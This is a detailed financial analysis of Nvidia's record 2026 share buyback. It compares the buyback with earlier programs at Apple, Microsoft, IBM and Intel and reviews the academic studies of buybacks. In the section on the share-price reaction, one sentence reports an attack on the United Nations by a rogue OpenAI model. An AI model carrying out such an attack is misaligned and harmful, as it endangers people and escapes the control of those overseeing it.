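Measured in months of free cash flow, Nvidia's record is ordinary. Its fourteen months is close to Apple's thirteen in 2013 and 2024, and well below Apple's figure in 2018 or Microsoft's in 2004. Authorizations that set no record fall in the same range, including Microsoft's $60 billion in 2021 (about thirteen months) and Alphabet's $70 billion in 2022 (about twelve). Boards of large technology companies seem to authorize roughly a year's free cash flow at a time, perhaps because they review buybacks about once a year.

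But Nvidia's board had already approved $80 billion in May. Together, the two 2026 approvals equaled almost 22 months of free cash flow, about the same number of months as Apple approved in 2018. Nvidia had $235 billion available after the September vote and expects to spend it in 16 months. That would take about $14.7 billion a month, not counting dividends, while its free cash flow averaged $10.6 billion a month over the year to July.

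The choice of period matters because Nvidia's cash flow varies so much from quarter to quarter. At the April quarter's rate, the company would take nine months to generate $150 billion, and at the July quarter's rate it would take 21 months. A full year's figure smooths out the tax payments and much of the delay in collecting bills.

Measuring a buyback in months of past cash flow doesn't account for growth. The $25 billion that Nvidia approved in August 2023 equaled 29 months of free cash flow at the time, the most of any approval discussed here. Over the following year, free cash flow more than quadrupled to about $47 billion, so the $25 billion equaled little more than six months' worth. Nvidia's next three approvals equaled about thirteen, ten and eight months. The September increase broke that decline, which suggests that the board was looking further ahead than usual or expected cash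 flow to grow more slowly, but past cash flow doesn't show which.

### Cash earned and cash saved

The earlier record-setters could draw on savings in a way Nvidia can't. In June 2004, Microsoft had no debt and about $61 billion of cash and short-term investments, equal to four and a half years of free cash flow. Those savings could have covered the $30 billion buyback and most of the $32 billion special dividend. The buyback equaled 27 months of free cash flow, a size that reflects years of saving more than a surge in earnings.

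In 2013, Apple had more than enough cash to cover its shareholder returns, but foreign subsidiaries held about $102 billion of its $145 billion in cash and securities. American law then taxed overseas profits when a company brought them home, at up to 35% minus the tax it had already paid abroad. Apple preferred to leave the money abroad and borrow. A week after it raised its buyback authorization, it sold $17 billion of bonds to help pay for the shareholder returns.

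A December 2017 tax law ended that arrangement. It imposed a one-time tax on past overseas profits, at 15.5% for those held in cash and 8% for the rest, whether or not the company brought the money home. Apple expected to pay about $38 billion. It could then use its foreign cash in the United States without further federal tax. In early 2018 it said it aimed to bring its cash and debt into balance over time, and the $100 billion authorization followed in May. Apple then had $145 billion more in cash and securities than it owed, enough to cover the whole authorization. Nearly half of the 22 months in the table can be attributed to the tax change, which released money from earlier years.

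By 2024 Apple had spent much of the surplus, and its $110 billion came mostly from annual earnings. Nvidia relies even more on current earnings. In July 2026 it held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities and owed $33.4 billion. After subtracting debt, its holdings would have covered about 15% of the September increase. It also held $42.8 billion of listed shares in other companies, but it would have to sell them to pay for repurchases, and the value of many of them depends on the same AI boom as its own business. In this respect, the $150 billion reflects current AI sales more than Apple's $100 billion reflected iPhone sales in 2018.

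In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $39.0 billion on repurchases, $6.3 billion on dividends and $4.5 billion on taxes related to employees' shares. It also invested $35.2 billion in other companies, net of stakes it sold. The total of $85 billion was about $15 billion more than its free cash flow for the half-year. Nvidia raised $24.9 billion of new debt in the July quarter.

Higher profits would close some of that gap. Nvidia turned about 60% of its operating income into free cash flow in the first half of the year. At that rate, the October quarter's operating income would produce about $46 billion of free cash flow a quarter, just above the $45 billion needed to finish the buyback on time. But the dividend costs another $6 billion a quarter, which leaves nothing for new stakes in other companies. To finish on time, Nvidia would have to earn more than it did in the October quarter,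 invest less, or borrow again.

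## Repurchase records: how much is actually bought

In the first nine months of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent about $62 billion on its own shares, already about 50% more than in all of fiscal 2026. But it would have to buy about twice as fast to use up its authorization by January 2028.

### What Nvidia has bought

The best record of a buyback is the report that every listed American company files each quarter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Since 2004 the SEC has made companies list their purchases month by month, with the number of shares and the average price. In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported buying 203 million shares for $39.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, an average of about $196 a share. (The $39.0 billion in its cash flow statement is slightly lower, probably because Nvidia had not yet paid for its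 last few trades or for the excise tax.)

Nvidia's results for the October quarter combined buybacks and dividends in one figure, $28.1 billion, but the unused authorization shows how much went on buybacks. Nvidia had $99.3 billion left on 26 July, and the board added $150 billion in September. That makes $249.3 billion, and $227.3 billion was left on 25 October, so Nvidia had used $22.0 billion. The dividend gives a check on this. At 25 cents on about 24.1 billion shares it cost $6.0 billion, which leaves $22.1 billion of the $28.1 billion for buybacks. (The press release for the July quarter put the July balance at $99.0 billion, which would make the October quarter's purchases $21.7 billion. The filing's figure fits the dividend check better.)

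Nvidia's annual share repurchases have grown quickly but unevenly. Equibles, a financial data site that draws on company filings, lists $9.5 billion in fiscal 2024, $33.7 billion in fiscal 2025 and $40.1 billion in fiscal 2026.

Nvidia's pace varied a lot even within the July quarter. It spent about $6.2 billion in the first four weeks, $1.5 billion in the next four, and $11.8 billion in the last five. The last period began days after Nvidia sold about $25 billion of bonds. The shares were also cheapest then, at an average of $202, compared with $214 in the first four weeks. Nvidia did not give a reason for the uneven pace in its filing, but it may have been spending the new money, responding to the lower price, or catching up after staying out of the market while it arranged the bond sale.

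Apple still buys back more of its own stock than Nvidia does, despite Nvidia's record authorization. Nvidia spent roughly $65 billion on buybacks in the twelve months to October 2026, while Apple spent $86.4 billion in its fiscal 2026. In its latest quarter, Nvidia spent $22.0 billion, about the same as Apple's quarterly average.

### The pace needed to finish

Nvidia needs to repurchase about $45 billion of stock a quarter to finish on time. One of the five remaining quarters has an extra week, so a weekly rate is slightly more precise.

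| Period | Weeks | Repurchases | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 quarter | 13 | $20.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| July 2026 quarter | 13 | $19.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 27 July to 27 September 2026 | 9 | about $14 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 28 September to 25 October 2026 | 4 | about $8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Needed, 26 October 2026 to 30 January 2028 | 66 | $227.3 billion | $3.4 billion |

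Nvidia seems to have bought slightly faster in the four weeks after the announcement, though part of the change could come from rounding in the $235 billion figure. Nvidia had bought even faster in late June and July, at about $2.4 billion a week, before the September increase. Four weeks is too short to show whether Nvidia has begun the acceleration its timetable requires.

If Nvidia spent two more quarters buying at the October quarter's rate of $22 billion a quarter, it would have about $183 billion left to buy in the last three quarters of the schedule, or $61 billion a quarter.

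The stock market could absorb purchases on this scale. There are about 317 trading days in the 66 weeks, so Nvidia would need to buy roughly $720 million of shares a day. At about $230 a share, the price when the board's decision became public, that is 3.1 million shares. If 150 million Nvidia shares trade on an ordinary day, a cautious figure by 2025 standards, Nvidia's purchases would be about 2% of trading, compared with about 1% now.

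They would also fit easily within the limit in the SEC's Rule 10b-18. A company that buys its own shares on the open market could be accused of manipulating the price. If the company meets four conditions each day, the rule gives it a safe harbor, meaning the SEC won't treat the purchases as manipulation merely because of how the company made them. The company must use a single broker or dealer and stay out of the opening trade and the last minutes of the session. It may not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent sale price, whichever is higher. It may buy no more than 25% of the average daily volume over the previous four weeks.

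If 150 million Nvidia shares trade in a day, the volume limit is 37.5 million shares, or about $8.6 billion. At that rate, Nvidia could use its remaining authorization in 27 trading days. A company can legally exceed the limit, but it loses the automatic protection for that day. Many companies stop buying for several weeks before they publish results, unless they have given a broker fixed instructions in advance. Even if Nvidia bought on only half of trading days, it would need to buy about 4% of the volume on each.

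So neither the market nor the rule would stop Nvidia from finishing the buyback. If Nvidia falls behind, it will be because it lacks the cash or prefers to spend the money on something else. Nvidia states in its filing that the program "may be suspended at any time at our discretion".

### The payout pledge and the dividend

In June 2026, Huang pledged that Nvidia would return at least half of its free cash flow to shareholders through buybacks and dividends.

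The dividend was a small part of that total until Nvidia raised it in May 2026. In the October 2025 quarter, Nvidia paid $243 million in dividends and spent $12.5 billion on buybacks, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of its finance commentary. A year later, it paid about $6 billion in dividends and spent $22 billion on buybacks. Because of the larger dividend, the total returned to shareholders rose 121%, while buybacks rose only 76%.

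Nvidia pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share, or about $24 billion a year, on top of its buybacks. At a share price of $230, that is a yield of only about 0.4%.

The pledge and the authorization together give a rough ceiling on Nvidia's free cash flow. Using the whole $227.3 billion on time means buying back about $45.5 billion of stock a quarter, and $6 billion of dividends brings the total to $51.5 billion. If that is at least half of free cash flow, free cash flow is at most $103 billion a quarter.

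The pledge sets only a minimum payout, so it doesn't imply that Nvidia expects free cash flow of $103 billion a quarter. If free cash flow were $60 billion, the same $51.5 billion payout would be 86% of it and would still meet the pledge. If free cash flow were $51.5 billion, Nvidia could pay out all of it, and if it were lower, Nvidia could borrow the difference. The plan would break the pledge only if free cash flow went above $103 billion, and the board would then have to approve more buybacks or a larger dividend.

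The ceiling is also far above anything Nvidia has earned. If Nvidia kept turning about 60% of its operating income into free cash flow, it would need about $172 billion of operating income a quarter to generate $103 billion of free cash flow, more than double the October quarter's $77.5 billion of operating income. Nvidia could grow that much, since its revenue has just doubled in a year, but the size of the authorization is not evidence that the board expects it to.

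The pledge also does little to make Nvidia buy faster. Returning $28.1 billion a quarter, as it did in the October quarter, would satisfy the pledge as long as quarterly free cash flow stays below about $56 billion. Nvidia could keep the pledge and still have more than $100 billion of the authorization unused in January 2028, missing only its expected finishing date.

How strict the pledge is depends on the period it covers. Nvidia returned about 40% of its free cash flow in the April quarter and about 121% in the July quarter, or 65% across the two. In fiscal 2026 it returned about 43%, so a 50% minimum would have required it to return about $7 billion more.

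It is also unclear who is now committed to the pledge. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* that Huang had resigned the week before the November results. His departure doesn't cancel the pledge, but a new chief executive will find it easier to revise than Huang would have.

### Apple's record

Apple has bought back more stock than any other company, and has done so for long enough to show the effects of a very large program. The table shows the cash it spent on buybacks in each fiscal year, which ends in late September, and the number of shares outstanding at year-end, adjusted for later splits. The figures come from Apple's annual reports.

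| Fiscal year | Spent on repurchases | Shares at year end | Change in share count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $22.9 billion | 25.2 billion | −4.3% |
| 2014 | $45.0 billion | 23.5 billion | −6.8% |
| 2015 | $35.3 billion | 22.3 billion | −4.9% |
| 2016 | $29.7 billion | 21.3 billion | −4.3% |
| 2017 | $32.9 billion | 20.5 billion | −3.9% |
| 2018 | $72.7 billion | 19.0 billion | −7.2% |
| 2019 | $66.9 billion | 17.8 billion | −6.6% |
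| 2020 | $72.4 billion | 17.0 billion | −4.5% |
| 2021 | $86.0 billion | 16.4 billion | −3.2% |
| 2022 | $89.4 billion | 15.9 billion | −2.9% |
| 2023 | $77.6 billion | 15.6 billion | −2.5% |
| 2024 | $94.9 billion | 15.1 billion | −2.8% |
| 2025 | $90.7 billion | 14.8 billion | −2.3% |

Apple had 26.3 billion shares when it began buying them back in 2012, and the count had fallen by 44% by 2025. Someone who owned 1% of the company in 2012 and neither bought nor sold shares would have owned nearly 1.8% of it by 2025.

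As Apple's share price has risen, each dollar it spends on buybacks has bought less of the company. Apple cut its share count by 6.8% with $45 billion in fiscal 2014, but by only about a third as much with twice the money in fiscal 2025. Nvidia is starting its largest purchases at a market value about fifteen times Apple's in 2013. At $230 a share, Nvidia could buy about 990 million shares with the whole $227.3 billion, or 4.1% of the company, a smaller percentage than Apple removed in fiscal 2014 with a fifth of the money. New shares for employees would offset some of Nvidia's reduction.

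Apple has also used most of what its board authorized. Including fiscal 2026, it had bought about $903 billion of shares since 2012, out of about $1,015 billion authorized. If Apple used its oldest authorization first, it finished the record $110 billion from May 2024 around September 2025, sixteen months later. Nvidia has given itself the same amount of time to spend $235 billion.

Apple never had to speed up its buybacks much to use its authorizations, because it set them to follow its spending. It has spent between $67 billion and $95 billion in every fiscal year since 2018, including the pandemic year of 2020. Nvidia would need to spend about $180 billion a year to do the same, nearly double Apple's largest annual total. Apple bought about $26 billion of shares in the June 2024 quarter, one of its heaviest, while Nvidia would need to buy $45 billion every quarter.

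### How often companies finish

Most companies buy less reliably than Apple. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) followed 450 programs that American companies announced between 1981 and 1990. On average, the companies bought 74% to 82% of the announced shares within three years. The figure is a range because companies did not have to report their purchases at the time, so the researchers estimated them in several ways, such as from falls in the share count.

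More than half of the companies in the study bought everything they had announced, while about a tenth bought less than 5%. If Nvidia bought the average proportion, it would buy about $175 billion to $195 billion out of $235 billion. But few companies were close to the average, and the study counted purchases over three years, whereas Nvidia has given itself sixteen months.

In the study, companies bought more after their share price had fallen and when their cash flow was higher, including when it was higher than expected. Nvidia's heavier buying at lower prices in the July quarter fits that pattern, though one quarter could easily be chance. If the pattern holds, a strong share price or disappointing cash flow would slow Nvidia's buying.

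Companies probably complete more of their announced buybacks now than they did in the 1980s. *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior* (Bonaimé, 2015) found that after the SEC began requiring the monthly tables in 2004, companies announced fewer buybacks and completed more of what they announced. That makes sense, since an empty announcement is riskier when investors can check it a few months later.

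Nvidia's recent record is good. By October 2026 it had used all the buybacks its board approved from August 2023 to August 2025, and nearly $3 billion of the $80 billion approved in May. Completion rates can be misleading, however, if they are calculated from the wrong starting amount. Equibles shows that Nvidia had used 38.1% of a $62.2 billion program by April 2026, but $62.2 billion was only the unused balance in October 2025.

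Nvidia's record before the AI boom is less encouraging. In November 2018, the company said it intended to return another $3 billion to shareholders by the end of fiscal 2020. It bought $700 million of shares that winter. In March 2019 it agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, and then stopped buying its own shares. Equibles lists zero repurchases for fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2022, although Nvidia had about $7 billion of unused authorization throughout.

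That decision benefited shareholders because Mellanox's technology became an important part of Nvidia's data center business. But it also meant that Nvidia missed its target date for returning cash because it preferred another use for the money. The sums are much larger now, and so are the other uses for the money, including stakes in customers and commitments to suppliers.

Companies like Apple and Nvidia, which seek new buyback authorizations from their boards every year or so, nearly always use up the old ones eventually. It is unclear how long it will take to spend the $235 billion.

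### Michael Burry and stock-based pay

Even a completed buyback may not leave shareholders owning much more of the company. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that Nvidia's buybacks had mostly offset the shares it gave to employees. By his figures, Nvidia had spent $112.5 billion on repurchases since the start of 2018 but ended up with 47 million more shares outstanding. He concluded that stock-based pay had really cost $112.5 billion, and that it had halved the earnings that really belonged to shareholders.

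Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that it had repurchased $91 billion of its shares since 2018 and that Burry appeared to have wrongly included taxes on employees' shares. It also said its pay was in line with that of similar companies, and that employees' gains from a rising share price did not show the original grants had been excessive. Burry stood by his analysis.

Nvidia correctly stated how much it had spent on buybacks. The annual figures from Equibles for fiscal 2019 to 2025 add up to $54.9 billion, and Nvidia spent about $36 billion more in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, for a total of about $91 billion.

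But the other $21.5 billion was a real expense and belongs in any estimate of the cost of stock-based pay. Employees owe income tax on their shares when the shares vest (become their property). Nvidia withholds some of the shares and pays the tax in cash. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it issued 69 million shares, withheld 23 million of them, and paid $4.5 billion in tax. Paying the tax in cash kept the withheld shares out of the market, as a repurchase would have.

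Burry's share count was also about right when he published it, but it is now out of date. Nvidia had 606 million shares in January 2018, or about 24.24 billion after adjusting for two later splits. By July 2026, after about $134 billion of repurchases, the count had fallen by about 90 million, or 0.4%, to 24.15 billion.

Most of the improvement is recent. The table shows how many of the shares each company bought only offset newly issued ones, after accounting for shares withheld for tax.

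| Period | Shares bought | Net new shares | Fall in share count | New shares as share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, fiscal 2026 | 282 million | 109 million | 173 million | 39% |
| Nvidia, first half of fiscal 2027 | 203 million | 46 million | 157 million | 23% |
| Apple, fiscal 2024 | 499 million | 66 million | 433 million | 13% |

"Mostly offset" therefore fairly describes Nvidia's buybacks from 2018 to 2025 as a whole, but not those in 2026. More than three quarters of the shares it bought in the first half of fiscal 2027 reduced its share count. Nvidia still has a larger portion of its buyback offset than Apple did.

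Burry's conclusion that the pay cost $112.5 billion is harder to defend, because the figure depends heavily on when Nvidia bought back shares. Nvidia issued shares every year but repurchased none in fiscal 2020, 2021 or 2022, when they were far cheaper. It bought most of them back after the price had multiplied. If it had offset the new shares as it issued them, the same pay would have cost a fraction as much in cash, so the $112.5 billion includes the cost of the delay as well as the pay.

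He does have a point about the accounts, though. Companies record stock-based pay at the shares' value on the grant date and don't revise it if the price later rises. The 63 million shares that vested in the first half of fiscal 2027 had an average grant value of $54.60, or $3.4 billion in all. Nvidia paid about $196 a share for buybacks in the same months, and at that price the vested shares were worth $12.4 billion. Nvidia never deducts the other $9 billion from its reported profit, but shareholders have to pay it if the share count is to stay level.

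That gap should narrow unless the share price keeps multiplying. Nvidia made its new grants in the first half at an average of $183.74 a share, close to what it was paying to buy back stock. At the end of July employees held 168 million unvested shares, fewer than Nvidia had bought back in the previous six months. Even if all of them vested and Nvidia withheld none for tax, they would offset about a sixth of the shares that $227.3 billion would buy at $230 each.

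## Share prices and academic studies: what a large buyback signals

Nvidia could have kept buying its own shares for about another year without the September increase, so the board must have had some other reason to approve it. People who follow the company suggest that the board is confident about future cash flow, that it thinks the shares are cheap, or that Nvidia has more cash than it can invest profitably.

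### Confidence, cheap shares or too few investments

Huang said the authorization reflected confidence in Nvidia's long-term opportunity. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, largely agreed in Reuters' *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record US$150B as AI boom fuels growth* (2026). He said the AI buildout won't continue at its current pace forever, but that Nvidia was "signaling confidence that demand for its hardware and services has staying power". That is a more modest claim than Huang's, because demand can last for years without growing much.

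Economists usually trust a signal more when it is harder to fake. By that standard an authorization is a weak signal, because Nvidia can authorize $150 billion of buybacks and spend none of it. It still has some value as a signal, since companies usually buy most of what they announce and investors would notice if Nvidia didn't.

The argument that the shares are cheap is based on Nvidia's forward earnings multiple, the share price divided by analysts' expected earnings per share for the next 12 months. Reuters put it at about 16.5, the lowest since January 2015, compared with a 15-year average of 30. At the average multiple, the same expected earnings would have meant a share price of about $400 instead of about $225. Moadel (2026), in *NVIDIA Rises 2% as Board Authorizes Record $150B Buyback Increase*, called the decision "a statement from NVIDIA's board about what NVIDIA stock is worth".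 But Huang's statement didn't mention the share price, whereas Apple's finance chief cited the value of Apple's stock when he explained its buybacks.

A low price relative to forecast earnings is a bargain only if the forecasts are right. If Nvidia's earnings came in 45% below forecast, someone who bought at 16.5 times forecast earnings would have paid 30 times actual earnings. Some analysts mentioned in the same Reuters story took the low multiple as a sign that investors expected profit growth to slow.

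Higher interest rates made a multiple of 16.5 less of a bargain in 2026 than in 2015, because investors pay less for distant profits when safe bonds yield more. The 10-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.25% on the day of the announcement, its highest since mid-2007, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026). In January 2015 it yielded about 2%. Nvidia's board also has a poor record of spotting cheap shares. The company bought none in fiscal 2020, 2021 or 2022, when its shares cost a fraction of their 2026 price.

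The least flattering explanation for a sharp increase in payouts is that the company is running out of profitable investments, a Wall Street view that Axios described in May. The classic case is a fast-growing company that announces its first dividend. Axios pointed to a possible hint of slower growth in the results Nvidia published that day, which showed $60.4 billion in revenue from data center computing hardware, compared with the $60.8 billion analysts had expected. A miss of less than 1% is weak evidence, and Nvidia's total revenue has kept growing quickly since.

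Nvidia could run short of ways to invest in its own business even if its growth doesn't slow. Its operating income in the October quarter was more than eight times its operating expenses, so it would still have a huge surplus if it doubled those expenses, which include research. Because Nvidia designs chips and leaves the factories to others, it can't easily spend that much on its own operations. It has put tens of billions of dollars into other companies, including its customers, but that is different from investing in a new chip.

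All three explanations could be true at once.

### Evercore's comparison with Apple

Some analysts wanted Nvidia to pay out more to shareholders because they thought it would raise the stock's valuation multiple. In a note quoted by Axios, Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI compared Nvidia with Apple in 2016 and 2017, when Apple sharply raised its shareholder payouts. He wrote that Apple's example suggested a large program "could coincide with re-rating", meaning a higher multiple.

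Apple's share price did rise relative to earnings, from about 10 times the previous year's earnings in May 2016 to about 18 times at the end of 2017. But Apple spent less on buybacks in each of fiscal 2016 and 2017 than in fiscal 2014, and its spending didn't jump until fiscal 2018, after much of that rise. Over the same period, iPhone sales recovered, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway became a large shareholder, and Congress cut the corporate tax rate.

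An earlier period gives Lipacis' argument less support. Apple's multiple rose from about 10 when the company announced its $50 billion increase in April 2013 to about 16 in early 2015, then fell back to 10 by May 2016, even though Apple kept buying back shares throughout. A higher multiple can accompany large buybacks, but Apple's history is poor evidence that buybacks cause one.

According to figures from Vivek Arya of Bank of America, Nvidia paid out 47% of its free cash flow between 2022 and 2025, compared with about 80% at similar companies (Parameter, 2026). Arya thought larger payouts could attract a broader range of investors and narrow the gap in valuation. That is plausible for funds that need income, but Nvidia's dividend is still only about 0.4% of its share price.

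### How an event study works

Researchers measure the effect of an announcement with an event study. They estimate how the share price would have moved that day without the news, and subtract that from the actual move. The difference is called the abnormal return.

The simplest estimate is the return on the whole market. A better one allows for the fact that some shares swing more than others:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

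Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the share's daily returns over a period before the announcement, often about a year. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.5 and the market falls 1%, the share's expected return is −1.5%. If the share rises 1% that day, its abnormal return is 2.5 percentage points.

Researchers then compare the abnormal return with the share's usual unexplained movements. A single company's result is often too small to distinguish from those movements, so they average over hundreds or thousands of announcements. Unrelated news, such as a scandal at one company and a new product at another, roughly cancels out, leaving whatever the announcements have in common.

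An event study also measures only the reaction to the unexpected part of a buyback, because the share price will already reflect what investors expected before the announcement. Analysts had been pressing Nvidia to return more cash since at least May, so investors may have partly anticipated the September increase, though probably not its size.

### Nvidia's shares on 28 September

Nvidia's shares closed up 1.68% on the day of the announcement, while the S&P 500 fell 0.77%, according to Xinhua. Other chipmakers did much worse. The table shows their closing moves, as reported by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *美股三大指数集体收跌，纳指跌0.92%，光通信、存储芯片板块跌幅居前* (2026).

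| Benchmark | Move on 28 September | Nvidia's move minus the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.77% | 2.45 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.92% | 2.60 points |
| AMD and Marvell | each down more than 3% | more than 4.7 points |
| Intel | down more than 5% | more than 6.7 points |
| Qualcomm | down more than 7% | more than 8.7 points |
| Arm | down more than 8% | more than 9.7 points |

Nvidia's abnormal return was between about 2.5 and nearly 10 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the S&P 500, its expected return was about −1.5% and its abnormal return was about 3.2 percentage points.

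The larger figures probably exaggerate the buyback's effect. Intel, AMD and Arm had surged a week earlier on enthusiasm about a new AI agent from Meta, so they had recent gains to lose (Venema, *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, 2026). Qualcomm had its own problems, including a dispute with Samsung over manufacturing prices (StockStory, *Why Qualcomm (QCOM) Stock Is Down Today*, 2026).

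Early that morning, when investors already knew about the buyback, Nvidia was up 2%, while AMD and a fund that holds a broad range of chip stocks were each down 1%, by Moadel's figures. Later in the morning, Nvidia was up 1.68% and the main index of chip stocks was down 3%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股芯片股多数走低 Arm跌近10% 费城半导体指数跌3%* (2026). The gap had widened because the other companies fell, not because Nvidia rose further. The early gap of about 3 points is therefore probably a better estimate of the buyback's effect than the later ones.

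Even a move of 2.5 or 3 points could be chance. If Nvidia's daily moves not explained by the market followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the stock would move at least 2.45 points away from the market on about one trading day in five without any announcement.

Other news that day also makes the result harder to interpret. Oil prices and bond yields rose after President Trump rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) also mentioned an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. Nvidia happened to release two free tools for controlling rogue AI agents the same day, which may explain some of its gain.

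An abnormal return of 2.45% on a company of Nvidia's size is worth more than $130 billion. The similarity to the $150 billion authorization is a coincidence. A buyback at a fair price doesn't raise the company's value by the amount spent, so any gain has to come from what investors learned or from what they think Nvidia would otherwise have done with the money.

Measuring over a longer period doesn't isolate the buyback's effect on the share price. By 6 October Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion, nearly 10% more than at the announcement, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). But AMD shares had also just set a record, and its chief executive had said demand for computing was still outrunning supply.

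Even a perfectly measured one-day gain couldn't show why the board acted, because all three explanations are consistent with a gain. Investors would bid up the shares if they thought the board knew of strong future orders, if they thought managers had noticed that the shares were underpriced, or if they were relieved that Nvidia wouldn't waste its spare cash. A fall would have been slightly more informative, since it would have suggested that investors saw the buyback as a warning about growth.

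Nvidia's shares wobbled after it announced the $80 billion authorization in May, but the move is no better as a test of how investors responded to the buyback, because the company published its quarterly results at the same time.

### What happened after earlier buybacks

The three explanations differ more in their predictions for later years. If managers are signaling confidence, profits should be higher than investors expected. If the shares are undervalued, they should return more than similar shares once other investors notice. If the company is short of investment opportunities, its growth and spending should slow.

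Ikenberry, Lakonishok and Vermaelen tested the cheap-shares explanation in *Market Underreaction to Open Market Share Repurchases* (1995). They studied 1,239 buybacks that American companies announced between 1980 and 1990. The shares gained about 3.5% on average around the announcement. Over the next four years, they returned 12.1 percentage points more than shares of companies with a similar size and ratio of book value to market value. (Book value is what the accounts show a company's assets to be worth, minus its debts.)

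Nearly all of that later gain came from companies whose shares looked cheap. Companies with the highest ratios of book value to market value beat their benchmarks by 45.3 percentage points over four years, while those with the lowest ratios showed no reliable gain. Nvidia belongs in the second group because its market value was well over ten times its book value, even though its multiple was low by its own standards.

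This pattern may also no longer hold. Fu and Huang (2016), in *The Persistence of Long-Run Abnormal Returns Following Stock Repurchases and Offerings*, found that the later gains disappeared for American buybacks announced between 2003 and 2012. They suggested that markets had become more efficient and that companies now bought back shares for ordinary business reasons more often than to exploit a low price.

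Michael Jensen made the best-known case for returning spare cash in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He defined free cash flow more narrowly than accountants do, as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth funding. Managers are tempted to keep it because running a larger company brings more power and often more pay. His main example was the oil industry, which had far more cash after oil prices rose in the 1970s and spent much of it on unprofitable exploration and on businesses it didn't understand.

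On this view, a buyback can be good news when a company has few good projects to invest in. But Jensen thought a promise of future payouts was weak because managers can break it. He preferred debt because lenders can take a company to court if it doesn't pay. A buyback authorization is weaker than a promise because it doesn't commit the company to a payout.

*The Information Content of Share Repurchase Programs* (Grullon and Michaely, 2004) examined about 4,400 programs announced between 1980 and 1997 for signs that the companies were maturing. The companies' profitability did not improve afterwards relative to similar companies, and if anything it declined, whereas it should have improved if managers were signaling better profits. The companies also cut capital expenditure and research, and their shares became less risky. Investors reacted most favorably when the company seemed likely to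 overinvest, as Jensen's argument predicts.

This is the best evidence that large buybacks are a sign of maturity, but Nvidia doesn't yet fit the pattern, because its revenue was still doubling and its orders to suppliers were growing even faster. If its research spending leveled off over the next two years while the buybacks continued, it would look much more like the companies in the study.

*Signaling Safety* (Michaely, Rossi and Weber, 2021) found that after companies raised their dividends, their cash flow became steadier but didn't grow unusually fast. A dividend increase may therefore signal confidence in steadier cash flow rather than in rapid growth, and investors may learn more about Nvidia's future cash from its larger dividend than from the $150 billion buyback increase. Steadier cash would also fit Bourne's remark about staying power better than it would fit a forecast of rapid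 growth.

Buybacks have also become so common that each one probably carries less information. Kahle and Stulz found in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?* (2021) that American industrial companies' average annual payouts, adjusted for inflation, were more than three times as high between 2000 and 2019 as between 1971 and 1999. Higher profits explained somewhat under half of the increase. The rest came from companies paying out a larger share of their profits, in large part because they were older and larger and had more spare cash.

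Executives may have personal reasons for a buyback. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) found that companies bought back more shares when more of the chief executive's own shares were about to vest, and that weaker long-term returns tended to follow. But *Share Repurchases on Trial* (Guest, Kothari and Venkat, 2023) compared companies that bought back heavily with others and found little support for the claim that buybacks generally inflate share prices, raise executive pay or reduce investment. Nvidia's announcement contains nothing that helps show whether its executives had personal reasons for the increase.

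### How far the studies apply to Nvidia

Most of the companies in these samples were much smaller than Nvidia. IBM, the most valuable American company for much of the 1980s, was worth about $100 billion at its peak, roughly a fiftieth of Nvidia's value in September 2026. Most of the others were far smaller than IBM.

Company size matters most for the idea that managers know something investors don't. A small manufacturer might have two analysts following it, so investors can learn something new from its buyback. Parameter counted 42 analysts who had recently rated Nvidia when it announced its May authorization, and investors also study its suppliers and customers for clues. In the 1995 study, announcements by the largest companies moved the share price much less than those by the smallest. Even so, Nvidia's managers know its order book better than anyone outside the company.

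The programs in the 1995 study were also larger relative to the companies. The average one covered between 6% and 7% of the company's shares, while Nvidia's increase was about 2.7% of its market value. A proportionally smaller buyback should be a weaker signal.

Nvidia's size matters less for Jensen's argument, because a company with too much cash can waste it at any scale. Grullon and Michaely's comparison is harder to apply to Nvidia. They matched each company with similar ones that hadn't announced a buyback, and no other company has Nvidia's combination of size, growth and profit margin.

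### IBM and Intel

IBM is one of two closer comparisons to Nvidia, both large technology companies that critics of buybacks often cite. It spent about $70 billion on its own shares between 2010 and 2014, more than it spent on research and capital expenditure combined. It had promised investors operating earnings of at least $20 a share by 2015, and a falling share count made that target easier to approach. Net income rose 11% between 2010 and 2013, while earnings per share rose 30%.

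IBM's revenue fell from $107 billion in 2011 to $79 billion in 2017, partly because it sold some businesses and partly because customers moved to cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft. IBM gave up on the $20 target in October 2014. An investor who took the buybacks as a sign that IBM was short of good investments would have been right.

Intel looked healthier when it was buying back shares. It spent about $38.5 billion on buybacks between 2018 and 2020, and its revenue set a record in each of those years. But it was already years late with one generation of manufacturing technology, in 2020 it announced a delay to the next, and TSMC took the lead. Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in 2025. This is the more worrying precedent for Nvidia, because Intel's record sales gave no sign that it was about to lose ground.

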